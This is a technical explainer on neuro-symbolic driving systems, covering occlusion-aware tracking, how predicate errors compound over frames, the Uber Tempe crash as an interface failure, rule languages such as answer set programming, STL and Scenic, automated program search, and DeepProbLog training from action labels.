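In one worked example, the system infers at time step 179 that a car has gone behind another. It predicts from the hidden car's earlier motion that the car will reappear at step 202, and computes where in the image this will happen. Another rule issues a warning if the car is due to reappear soon in front of the autonomous vehicle, so that the control software could slow the vehicle down.

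The evaluation compared tracking on KITTI with and without this reasoning:

| | Cars, without | Cars, with | Pedestrians, without | Pedestrians, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy | 45.7% | 50.5% | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Missed objects | 11,182 | 10,439 | 6,119 | 5,477 |
| False positives | 785 | 1,311 | 1,261 | 1,899 |
| Identity switches | 1,097 | 165 | 539 | 115 |

Tracking accuracy is 100% minus the misses, false positives and identity switches, as a percentage of the objects actually present, summed over all frames. An identity switch occurs when the program attaches an existing track to a different object or gives an object a new track. For pedestrians, the system had 642 fewer misses but 638 more false positives, so nearly all of the gain came from reducing identity switches, which is the purpose of anchoring. These fell from 539 to 115. However, the extra false positives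 matter for a stopping rule, and the system still missed about half of the pedestrian appearances. Anchoring can't help with a pedestrian the detector never found, because there is no track to continue.

The gain also depends on the scene. On MOT 2017, a general set of videos, accuracy rose by almost five points, but identity switches increased slightly, from 779 to 800. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020), a longer version of the paper, adds videos of crowds filmed from slightly above, where accuracy improved by only 1.2 points. Its explanation, that few people in such videos are fully hidden by others, seems reasonable.

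On KITTI, the reasoning ran at about 34 frames a second with the most accurate detector. On artificial scenes with many overlapping objects, it ran at about 32 frames a second for 10 tracks, 16 for 20 and 2 for 50. (The text of both papers gives 30 for 20 objects, which contradicts the table in the longer one.) At two frames a second, a car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres between updates, and 50 road users is not an extreme number for a city junction. The evaluation scored only the tracks, so it is unknown how often predicted reappearances happened or how many of the warnings were useful.

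### How the errors add up

If a vocabulary has five predicates and each is right in 95% of frames, independently of the others, all five are right in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of frames. If the errors are not independent, the figure could range from 75%, when no two errors fall in the same frame, to 95%, when all five predicates are wrong in the same frames. Some errors are harmless. For instance, when the light is red and `red_light` is true, the example rule returns "stop" regardless of the pedestrian predicates.

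Errors over time are more troublesome. Suppose `pedestrian_waiting` is wrongly true in 1% of the frames in which nobody is waiting, and one frame in which it is true is enough to make the car brake. If the system processes 10 frames a second, or 600 a minute, and the errors are independent from frame to frame, the car makes about six false stops a minute. If all three predicates in the rule have this error rate, it makes almost 18, because the rule joins them with "or" and any one of them can stop the car.

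One remedy is to require the predicate to be true in three consecutive frames. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a false positive in all three is 0.01³, or one in a million, for any given three frames, which gives about one false stop every 28 hours. Waiting for two more frames delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

Requiring three detections in a row causes a longer delay when the detector is unreliable. If it finds a real pedestrian in 69% of frames, again independently, three successes in a row take 6.6 frames on average, and the chance of getting them within the first half-second is only 53%. Requiring detections in three of the last five frames instead raises that chance to 82%, but increases false stops to about one every five hours.

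These figures are far too optimistic, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same. If a life-size picture of a person on an advertising board, low sun or a raindrop on the lens causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. Suppose the overall false-alarm rate is still 1%, but after a false alarm there is an 80% chance (an invented figure) that the next frame has one too. False alarms then come in runs, a little more than one run a minute, and 64% of the runs last at least three frames. With the three-frame rule, the car now makes a false stop about every 78 seconds. The rule removes roughly a third of the false stops, whereas the calculation that assumed independent frames predicted it would remove practically all of them.

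Waiting longer doesn't solve this, since the board stays where it is. A second sensor with different weaknesses can help more. Lidar measures the board as flat, but this helps only if someone has written code to use that information.

### Truth values or probabilities

Thresholds also discard the difference between scores of 0.51 and 0.99. For a woman with one foot off the kerb, the network might assign a probability of 0.45 to `pedestrian_crossing`, 0.45 to `pedestrian_waiting` and 0.1 to neither. With a threshold of 0.5, both predicates are false and the engine returns "go", although the network's probabilities imply a 90% chance that the car should stop.

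An interface that passes on the probabilities avoids this mistake if the engine combines them properly. One person can't be crossing and waiting at once, so the two probabilities should be added. The formula for independent predicates gives 1 − 0.55², or about 0.70, which is too low.

The car must either brake or not, so it still needs a threshold at the end, but the designer can now choose that threshold based on the consequences of each decision. If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of a pedestrian with priority exceeds about 0.1%. This only works if about one in a thousand of the scenes to which the network assigns 0.001 actually contains such a pedestrian, and checking this takes a great deal of data.

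Probabilities are also useful for hidden objects. The solver of Suchan and colleagues selects one best explanation for each frame. *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a robotics system that instead maintains many sampled versions of the scene, each weighted by how well it fits the measurements. When an object disappears near two others, some samples place it behind one and some behind the other.

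Representing the scene with many weighted samples seems right when a pedestrian is hidden behind one of two parked vans. A single best guess would leave out the possibility that she is behind the other van, and averaging the two positions would place her in the gap between them, where the camera shows that nobody is standing. But the samples take computing time, and they lose some of the transparency that engineers wanted from rules. After an accident, an engineer can easily check a log entry that gives `pedestrian_waiting` as false against the video, but a few thousand weighted scenes are harder to check.

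### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB, is an unusually detailed public record of how an interface can fail. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. After that, the software classified her as follows:

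| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
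| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of objects of its class and from the object's earlier positions. Whenever the software changed the object's class, it stopped using those earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no past, and usually predicted that this object would stay where it was. In anchoring terms, the sensors kept detecting her, but the software did not keep the same symbol attached to her.

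The software also gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crossing. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. At 10 frames a second, it had 56 frames in 5.6 seconds. If it had had even a 10% chance of recognising a pedestrian in each frame, independently, the chance of failing in all 56 would have been about 0.3%. This is only one case, but it shows that recognition errors in successive frames can be far from independent.

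When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, she was about 22 metres ahead. Stopping from 43 mph at the hardest braking the software allowed takes about 27 metres, even if the brakes reach full force at once. The software then waited another second before braking. Uber had added this delay to guard against false alarms, as the three-frame rule above does. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay, compared with 2.8 metres for the three-frame rule. It hit her at 39 mph.

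The crash had other causes. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over, was streaming a television programme on her phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists her failure to monitor the drive as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake in an emergency without the delay. It then replayed the recorded sensor data through the newer version. According to Uber, this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The newer version contained other improvements, so the replay doesn't show how much each change contributed.

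Uber's software wasn't strictly a neuro-symbolic system, but it had the same weak point. Under the example rule, `pedestrian_crossing` would have been false for all 5.6 seconds, because no object in the scene had the class "pedestrian". A predicate that doesn't depend on the class, such as `object_entering_path`, would have been safer, but only if the object kept the same track when its class changed. The hidden-object system might have failed here as well, because, as published, it assigns a detection to a track only if their classes match. A change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" would also have separated the pedestrian's new detections from her earlier track.

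### Systems that start from structured state

Many published neuro-symbolic driving systems avoid all of this by starting from structured state, a ready-made list of objects with their positions and speeds.

*Neuro-Symbolic Program Search for Autonomous Driving Decision Module Design* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that searches automatically for a decision program, using input from the CARLA simulator. The program receives points along the car's lane and the positions, speeds and accelerations of the six nearest vehicles within 70 metres. It processes no camera images, and its list of road users contains only vehicles, so it couldn't evaluate the pedestrian half of the example rule. Even with these exact measurements, a car driven by a program trained on several scenarios collided in 4% of 50 trials when following another car, in 10% when joining a roundabout and in 12%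 when merging at a crossroads. It collided in 20% on a left turn that the program hadn't trained on. An advantage of testing with exact measurements is that faulty detection can't explain any of these collisions. The collision rate could well be higher with a real detector, but the experiments don't show by how much.

In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, by Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah (2023), a car learns by trial and error when to change lanes on a motorway, while logical rules remove unsafe lane changes from its options. The rules use the car's speed and its distances to eight surrounding vehicles, both taken from highD, a dataset of recorded vehicle trajectories. Sharifi and colleagues report that the method avoided unsafe actions in both training and testing, and present it as a way to learn safely on real roads.

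That second claim goes beyond the experiment. The rules exclude lane changes that are unsafe according to the listed distances, so if a sensor misses a motorcycle in the next lane, no rule blocks the move. If each of the eight distances were right 99% of the time, independently, about one list in thirteen would contain an error.

Several of the rule sets in the previous section were tested on recorded trajectories or written descriptions of scenes. This is a sensible way to check whether the rules are consistent and whether a program applies them correctly, but it does not show whether the predicates would be correctly grounded in a moving car.

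Researchers could narrow the gap with little effort by deliberately corrupting the structured state, for example by deleting or misclassifying a pedestrian. The errors would have to persist across frames, as they did in Tempe. If they were sampled independently for each frame, a three-frame rule would remove nearly all of them, and the system would look much safer than it is.

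## Writing the rules in a domain-specific language

A rule engine cannot apply an English sentence, so someone has to write the example rule in a formal language. Engineers often choose a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language made for one subject. A general-purpose language such as Python could express the same rule, but a DSL is easier to search and to check automatically. The drawback is that some decisions cannot be written in a DSL.

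### What a DSL fixes

Every DSL has primitives, the smallest items a program can refer to, and a grammar, which determines how they can be combined. Suppose the primitives are the three predicates of the example rule and the grammar allows only "and" and "or". A decision rule assigns "stop" or "go" to each of the eight combinations of truth values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This DSL can express 18 of them, including the example rule. Adding "not" to the grammar makes all 256 expressible. But the DSL still can't express rules about cyclists or how long the light has been red, because it has no primitives for cyclists or time.

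Designers choose primitives to suit a task. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes a DSL that Verma and colleagues used in 2018 for TORCS, a car-racing simulator, in which the function `peek` returns a sensor reading, such as the latest engine speed. A race track has no traffic lights, so a racing program needs no primitive for them.

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger DSL for testing driving software against traffic law. Its primitives describe the road from the driver's point of view. For example, `PriorityPedsAhead` is true when a pedestrian with right of way is ahead, so a rule about giving way needs only that one term for the pedestrian. The hard part is in the library code behind the term, which works out the area in front of the car, looks for a pedestrian there, and uses the distance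 to a crosswalk to estimate whether the person is likely to cross. The DSL has no separate primitives for crossing and waiting pedestrians, so a rule that treats them differently would need a new primitive.

### The rule as a logic program

Answer set programming, which the hidden-object system used to explain its detections, can also make driving decisions. In simplified form, the example rule becomes:

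```
stop :- red_light, not exception.
stop :- pedestrian_crossing(P).
stop :- pedestrian_waiting(P).
go   :- not stop.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". P stands for any pedestrian in the scene, so the same program works for any number of pedestrians. The first line is a default, a rule that holds unless an exception applies. The last line makes the car go whenever the program cannot derive `stop`.

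Exceptions are easy to add. Chinese law prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, but in the wording quoted by *REDriver* (2024), "vehicles turning right can pass" if they do not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. Leaving out the other vehicles, this takes one more line:

```
exception :- turning_right.
```

Nobody has to edit the existing lines, and a car turning right still stops for pedestrians. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) would class this as a weak exception because it stops the default from applying without establishing the opposite conclusion. A strong exception would establish that conclusion, for example that the car must go because a police officer is waving it through.

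*AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving system built on 35 rules of this kind. For each action, some rules give reasons to consider it and others block it. For instance, a red light blocks accelerating. Another rule blocks a right turn if the car's predicted path crosses anyone else's, which is why the system waited for pedestrians in one scene from the KITTI videos. The system can also print a proof of each decision, listing the rules and facts that led to it.

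Kothawade and colleagues argue that such a system will never decide wrongly if its rules and inputs are correct. That condition is hard to guarantee, as one of their printed proofs illustrates. The car changes lanes because the left lane is clear, and the lane counts as clear because there is "no evidence" of a vehicle or pedestrian in it. If the detector missed a motorcycle, the system would still count the lane as clear.

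Answer set programming has a second kind of negation. As *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) explains, `not stop` succeeds when the program cannot prove `stop`, while `-stop` succeeds only if some rule proves that `stop` is false. An engineer could change the last line to `go :- -stop` and let the program derive `-stop` only when the network has detected a green light and had a clear view of an empty crossing and kerb. If a parked van hides the kerb, the program then derives neither `stop` nor `go`, and another rule can make the car slow down. This design seems better for a pedestrian rule, although it requires the interface to report which areas the sensors could see as well as what they detected.

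Speed is a weakness of this approach. Before it reasons, a solver such as Clingo replaces each variable with every object it could stand for. Logic programmers call this step "grounding" (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, 2026), but it is unrelated to connecting symbols to the world. A single rule about pairs of road users, applied to 50 road users over 20 time steps, becomes about 50,000 rules. Kothawade and colleagues avoid this step with the solver s(CASP), which starts from a question and searches only the rules relevant to it. Their system still took 0.4 seconds on average for a city scene and up to 0.87 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 12 metres. These times do not include perception, because people had annotated the scenes by hand. Manas and Paschke list heavy computation and difficult real-time integration as the main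 drawbacks of formal logic methods in general, though Wei and AbdAlmageed run Clingo inside a current planner.

The program above also does not measure how severely a car breaks a rule, so stopping 10 centimetres over the line counts as the same violation as never braking.

### The rule as a condition over time

Signal temporal logic, or STL, describes how quantities such as speed change over time. In STL, G means "always" and F[0,3] means "at some point in the next three seconds". Adapting the formula that Sun, Poskitt and colleagues wrote for red lights, the example rule becomes:

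G( `line_within_2m` ∧ (`red_light` ∨ `pedestrian_crossing` ∨ `pedestrian_waiting`) → F[0,3] speed < 0.5 )

In words, whenever the stop line is at most 2 metres ahead and any of the three predicates is true, the car's speed must fall below 0.5 km/h within three seconds.

STL also gives each formula a numerical margin, called its robustness, which is positive if the car satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. The margin of "speed < 0.5" is 0.5 minus the speed. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the margins involved, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the car's speed, measured once a second, is 20, 9, 3 and 0.2 km/h. The four margins are −19.5, −8.5, −2.5 and 0.3. "Eventually" takes the largest, so the car meets the deadline with a margin of 0.3. If the last speed were 2 km/h, the margin would be −1.5, and if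 the car had stayed at 20 km/h throughout, it would be −19.5, whereas a yes-or-no check would give the same result for both failures.

The margin is useful for testing, because a program can repeatedly alter a simulated scene in whichever direction brings the car closer to a violation. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues did this with Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Their tool splits a formula into the different ways of breaking it and looks for a test of each. The example rule can be broken by failing to stop for a red light, for someone crossing or for someone waiting. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws tested. The simulator gave Apollo exact object data, so these were not failures of perception. Manas and colleagues describe another use, in which a neural network learns from the margins to predict when other drivers are about to break a rule.

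An STL formula can easily miss the point of the rule it encodes. Suppose a car travelling at 20 km/h begins to brake 2 metres before the line and slows evenly to a halt over three seconds. It satisfies the formula above, but it covers more than 8 metres and stops about 6 metres past the line, possibly on the crossing. The published red-light formula has the same flaw if its time steps are about a second long. The red-light formula in *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) instead prohibits passing the stop line, so this car would violate it.

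The margin can also be misleading when a formula joins a condition on speed with one on distance, because it is then the smaller of two numbers in different units. Converting the speed from km/h to metres per second can change which number is smaller, even though the car has driven in the same way.

STL also cannot express permission. The Chinese rule permits a right turn at a red light, but Sun, Poskitt and colleagues translated it as a requirement. If the car is turning right and nobody has priority over it, its speed must rise above 0.5 km/h within two time steps, so a driver who legally waits for green violates the formula. Deontic logic can distinguish permissions from obligations, and Manas and colleagues report that researchers used it in early work on traffic rules.

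An STL formula determines whether a given trajectory satisfies a rule. To decide how to drive, the car also needs a planner that searches for a trajectory that satisfies the formula.

### The rule as an if-then program

The third version looks like ordinary code:

```
if red_light and not turning_right:
    target_speed = 0
elif pedestrian_crossing or pedestrian_waiting:
    target_speed = 0
else:
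    target_speed = cruising_speed
```

This program returns exactly one decision for every scene, almost instantly. The order of its branches sets their priority. If an officer's signal should override the light, the engineer puts a branch for it at the top.

Long programs of this kind are difficult to maintain. Each new exception requires editing a branch or adding one in the right place, and a misplaced branch can silently disable a later one. The program also has no memory unless the programmer adds it. To make the car wait until the crossing has been empty for two seconds, the programmer needs a timer and code to reset it, whereas an STL formula can specify the two seconds directly.

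| | Answer set programming | Signal temporal logic | If-then program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Conclusions, including a decision | Verdict on a trajectory, with a margin | One decision per scene |
| Easy to express | Defaults, exceptions, any number of objects | Deadlines, durations, size of a violation | Fixed priorities |
| Difficult or impossible to express | Size of a violation | Permissions | Durations, without added memory |
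| Adding the right-turn exception | One new line | A longer condition | A change to an existing branch |

The three can be used together, with an if-then program making the decisions on the road and an STL monitor checking them, but none of them makes the predicates more reliable.

### Scenic and other languages for test scenes

All three versions start from a scene and end with a decision or a verdict. Scenic, a DSL from researchers mostly at the University of California, produces the scenes. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the road users in them (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The programmer states what the scenes should have in common and adds hard constraints, which every scene must meet, and soft constraints, which need not always hold. Scenic samples the rest. For example, a program of about 20 lines generates varied scenes of bumper-to-bumper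 traffic.

To test the example rule, a Scenic program could place a pedestrian at random within 1.5 metres of the kerb, turned at a random angle to the road, with the car 20 to 60 metres away. The program would not specify whether the car should stop. Because the program sets the pedestrian's position and angle, the tester could work out the correct value of `pedestrian_waiting` for every image and compare it with the network's output. Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to train, test and debug perception networks.

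The two kinds of language differ mainly in purpose. Scenic can also define a decision policy, which sets how a simulated driver reacts to events. Conversely, *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses STL to describe dangerous test scenes. In one, a pedestrian begins off the road and crosses it at up to 3.5 m/s.

Answer set programming can generate tests as well. Bartocci and colleagues start from OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry language in which a tester describes the intended situation without specifying how to produce it. Their overtaking example requires one car to start 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, move one lane to the left, and finish 5 to 10 metres ahead of it in the original lane. The answer set solver Clingo finds a sequence of manoeuvres that fits the description, a motion planner turns the sequence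 into trajectories, and a monitor checks that the result still matches the description.

### Letting a search write the program

In all of these examples, a person wrote the program. Sun and colleagues designed Neuro-Symbolic Program Search, the method with exact simulator inputs mentioned in the previous section, to automate this step. They presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2020, arguing that researchers usually assembled neuro-symbolic models by hand, which took time and tended to produce suboptimal programs.

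The DSL has primitives for driving attributes, such as speed and acceleration, and if-else statements to combine them. Every program begins with an operation called Filter, which extracts the lane points, speeds, accelerations and bounding boxes from the input. It ends with Query, which returns a target speed and a target point on the lane. A conventional planner and controller then turn these into steering and throttle.

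The operations in between are either numerical, such as Intersect and Union, or logical. Three logical operations determine the car's driving phase from its distance to the vehicle ahead and both vehicles' speeds and accelerations. In the deceleration phase the car is too close and should slow down, in the follow-up phase it keeps its distance, and in the catch-up phase it has fallen behind. In an example program for a right turn, the car counts as approaching an intersection if it is moving and the intersection is nearer than a set distance. If it is also in the right-hand lane, the program selects the deceleration phase, and Query returns a speed and a lane point to match.

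Each program is a chain of 12 slots, called cells, in which the output of each cell goes to the next. The search has to choose one of 12 candidate operations for each cell. That gives 12¹², or about 8.9 trillion, possible programs, though many of them presumably behave alike. Testing each for one second would take roughly 280,000 years.

Sun and colleagues therefore search by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. It repeatedly makes small changes to a set of numbers to reduce a measure of error. A choice between two operations cannot be changed slightly, so each cell stores a probability for each of its 12 candidates, and training adjusts these probabilities.

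The method picks an operation with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the logarithm of each candidate's probability. It then gives each candidate a weight proportional to e^(total/λ), where total is the resulting sum and λ is a setting called the temperature. These weights change smoothly with the probabilities, which gives training a gradient to use. Taking the candidate with the highest total would select operations with the right frequencies, but a small change in a probability usually wouldn't change the selection, so training would get no useful gradient. For two candidates with totals of 1.0 and 0.5, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38 when λ is 1, and 0.993 and 0.007 when λ is 0.1. As λ approaches zero, the weight of the candidate with the highest total approaches 1.

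Sun and colleagues use this limit, so only one operation runs in each cell. This suits logical operations, because a mixture of 62% deceleration phase and 38% catch-up phase has no clear meaning. Training makes an operation more probable if choosing it reduced the error.

Sun and colleagues measure the program's error by comparing its driving with a person's, because it is hard to write a formula for good driving that covers comfort as well as safety. They recorded a person driving in the CARLA simulator, then trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the person's choices from the program's. The program improves by making choices that are harder to distinguish from the person's. This method is called generative adversarial imitation learning.

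The same training also tunes two numbers. These are coefficients for the safe distance, and they set the boundaries between the three phases:

| Boundary | Set by hand | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration and follow-up | 1.5 | 1.87 |
| Follow-up and catch-up | 2.0 | 2.16 |

If the coefficients multiply a safe distance of 20 metres, the hand-set program slows down when the gap is below 30 metres and catches up when it exceeds 40. The learned program is more cautious. It slows down below about 37 metres and catches up above 43, so the range in which it simply follows is about 6 metres wide instead of 10.

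### What the search achieved

Sun and colleagues report that their programs drove more safely and smoothly than a neural network trained by the same imitation method and than a rule-based program with the hand-set coefficients. The collision rates mentioned in the previous section are for a single program trained on the first three situations below:

| Situation | Collisions in 50 trials | Rate |
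|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 2 | 4% |
| Merging at a crossroads | 6 | 12% |
| Merging at a roundabout | 5 | 10% |
| Turning left at a crossroads (unseen) | 10 | 20% |

In a separate test at the roundabout, the collision rate was 10% at the two training speeds, 21 and 25 km/h, and 12% at a new speed, 35 km/h. Sun and colleagues conclude that the program generalises and drives safely, with a low collision rate. It is fair to say that the program generalises to the new speed, which added one collision, but hard to accept that it drives safely when the car crashed in one left turn out of five. Fifty trials are also too few to estimate the rates precisely, and the true rate for the left turn could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%.

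The search wrote the rules, replacing the manual work that Sun and colleagues had complained about. Nobody had to decide which operation should follow which, or guess the two coefficients. But people still built the vocabulary and the interface by hand. They designed the 12 operations, defined the three phases, chose the inputs, and fixed the first and last steps. "Deceleration phase" is already a judgement about traffic, and the search could only select it from the options it was given.

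*FLoRA* (2025) describes a later system that learns rules for scoring candidate trajectories. The system learns the rules' logical structure and numerical parameters from recordings of real driving that contain only good examples. In simulation, the learned rules outperformed both expert-written rules and neural scoring models. This is stronger evidence that rules can be learned instead of written by hand, but it does not show that their predicates are correctly grounded.

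### Testing the claim of completeness

Sun and colleagues state that their operations "constitute a complete set of neural symbols" for driving and can handle most scenarios. In logic, a set of connectives is complete if it can express every truth function, as "and", "or" and "not" can. Sun and colleagues don't prove completeness in this sense, so their claim depends on what the programs can do.

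The example rule refutes this claim because the inputs contain nothing about traffic lights. If two scenes differ only in the colour of the light, their inputs are identical, so any program built from these operations returns the same decision for both, and one of those decisions must be wrong. The same applies to pedestrians, who are also missing from the inputs. A longer search or more cells would not help. A narrower claim, that the operations suffice for following and merging with other vehicles, fits the experiments better, although the collision rates make even that uncertain.

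Sun, Poskitt and colleagues tested completeness in a better way, by counting how many rules written by somebody else their DSL could express. It could express 57 of the 60 relevant rules in China's traffic regulations, including 37 of the 40 rules specifically for vehicles. They considered one of the remaining rules, the duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff, too vague to express.

A count like this can still overstate what a DSL can express, because a designer can make almost any rule expressible by adding a primitive for its hardest part. Another Chinese rule requires drivers to confirm that it is safe before passing a flashing yellow light. A primitive called `safe_to_pass` would make the rule a single line, but someone would then have to write the code that determines whether passing is safe.

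### The case for and against a fixed language

The main argument for a fixed DSL is that it makes automatic search feasible. *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (2016) notes that most program synthesis methods of the time searched a DSL rather than a general-purpose language. Even 8.9 trillion programs are a finite set, whereas the number of possible Python programs is unlimited. A fixed chain of 12 operations also cannot loop forever, which a general-purpose program can. This argument has weakened now that language models can write general-purpose code directly, as in *From Road to Code*, which generates programs from driving videos.

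Supporters also argue that people can read the result. This is true of the four-line program above, but the evidence for more complicated rules is discouraging. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge whether STL specifications would always lead a team of simulated agents to win a game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

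The participants were also biased towards accepting specifications. They usually recognised the valid ones, but they were wrong more often than right about those that could let their team lose. Accepting a faulty specification is the more dangerous mistake for a driving rule. The task was harder than reading a single traffic rule, since it required thinking through every plan that a formula allows. But an engineer who approves a stopping rule has to do much the same, and could easily overlook the car that stops 6 metres past the line. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of how people misunderstand a related logic, found virtually no earlier work on such human factors. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

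Zheng and colleagues argue that designers often hard-code DSLs, which leaves the languages too inflexible for advanced reasoning or for cars that combine cameras, lidar and radar. They make a similar complaint about the hard-coded mappings between a network's outputs and a logic program's inputs. Their own proposal still needs DSLs at several levels, from sensor fusion to route planning, and in 2025 they listed designing suitable ones as future work. Such a language has to be simple enough for driving experts to use and expressive enough for complicated requirements, and these aims conflict.

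Adding a primitive as a thirteenth candidate operation in each cell would raise the number of possible programs in the method of Sun and colleagues from 8.9 trillion to about 23 trillion, which gradient descent could probably handle. The harder part, as with the `funeral_procession` predicate, is defining the new primitive and training a perception network to recognise it.

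## Training the perception network through the rules

A perception network usually learns a predicate such as `red_light` from images in which people have marked whether it is true. This predicate supervision takes a great deal of labour. Action labels take much less, because a car can record when its driver brakes. In the late 2010s, several research groups developed methods that train the network on action labels alone, using the rules to work out which predicates could have produced each action. According to Marconato and colleagues, this is now the usual way to train neuro-symbolic systems of this kind.

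Some action labels narrow down the predicate values much more than others. Under the example rule, "go" allows only one of the eight combinations of the three predicates, while "stop" allows the other seven. The examples below merge the two pedestrian predicates into one, `pedestrian`, to simplify the arithmetic, which leaves one combination for "go" and three for "stop".

### DeepProbLog: adding up the combinations

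Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, started from ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, and let a neural network supply those probabilities. The program finds every combination of facts that leads to a given action and adds up their probabilities. For the earlier example, with `red_light` at 0.9, `pedestrian` at 0.2 and the two independent, the combinations are:

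| `red_light` | `pedestrian` | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Stop |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Stop |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Stop |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Go |

The first three add up to 0.92, the probability of "stop". If the driver did stop, training should raise this number. To make this possible, DeepProbLog also computes derivatives, which measure how much the probability of "stop" changes when the probability of each predicate changes slightly. It passes them to the network, where standard training methods use them to adjust the weights.

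In the first tests of DeepProbLog, the network learned to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. It learned faster than an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly, and it could then add multi-digit numbers without further training. In another test, DeepProbLog learned to recognise the side of a coin and the colours of two balls from 256 games labelled only as wins or losses, and it made no mistakes in 64 new games.

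These tests were easier than driving partly because each digit, coin and ball had its own input, so the network could not confuse one object with another. A dashcam image shows the traffic light and the pedestrian together, and nothing prevents the output named `red_light` from responding to the pedestrian.

The sum also takes a lot of computation, because n predicates have 2ⁿ combinations. The 41 labels of the ROAD videos would give about two trillion. DeepProbLog reduces the work through knowledge compilation, which rewrites a formula as a circuit of additions and multiplications. For the stop rule, the circuit can add the probabilities of two mutually exclusive cases, one where the light is red and one where it is not red and there is a pedestrian. This gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 without listing the combinations, and each further predicate in the rule adds a few operations instead of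 doubling the work. But some rule sets don't compress this well, and no known method is fast for all of them.

### How a pedestrian can train the red-light predicate

Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light. The network, still early in training, gives `red_light` 0.6 and `pedestrian` 0.3. The recorded action is "stop". With r and p for the two probabilities:

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72

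The derivative is 1 − p = 0.7 for `red_light` and 1 − r = 0.4 for `pedestrian`. Training therefore raises the probability of both predicates, but it raises `red_light`, the wrong one, more. Training on human annotations of the predicates would have lowered `red_light` and raised `pedestrian`.

The effect on a typical network is slightly larger than these derivatives suggest, because the network computes a raw score for each predicate and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped function. Training then raises each score at a rate proportional to the predicate's current probability, so the score of `red_light` rises twice as fast. Suppose training continued on this image alone and could change the two scores separately. When the probability of "stop" reached 0.95, `pedestrian` would be at about 0.52 and `red_light` at about 0.90, even though the image contains no red light.

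Training on other images may not correct this. Training on "go" images lowers the network's scores for both predicates, but under the rule none of these images contains a pedestrian, so they don't penalize the network for treating pedestrians as red lights. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that a model with this fault can classify even an exhaustive training set perfectly.

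Which predicate the training favours depends on the starting values. If `pedestrian` had started at 0.6 and `red_light` at 0.3, the same arithmetic would have favoured the right predicate. *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (2023) proves a related winner-take-all theorem for labels that allow several answers. In a simple model with one output per possible answer, the acceptable answer that starts with the highest probability ends up with all the probability.

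Researchers disagree about how much the independence assumption contributes to such biases. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) considers the rule that a red and a green light cannot both be on. If a model treats the two lights as independent, it can fully satisfy this rule only by giving one of them zero probability of being on, even when nothing in the image indicates which.

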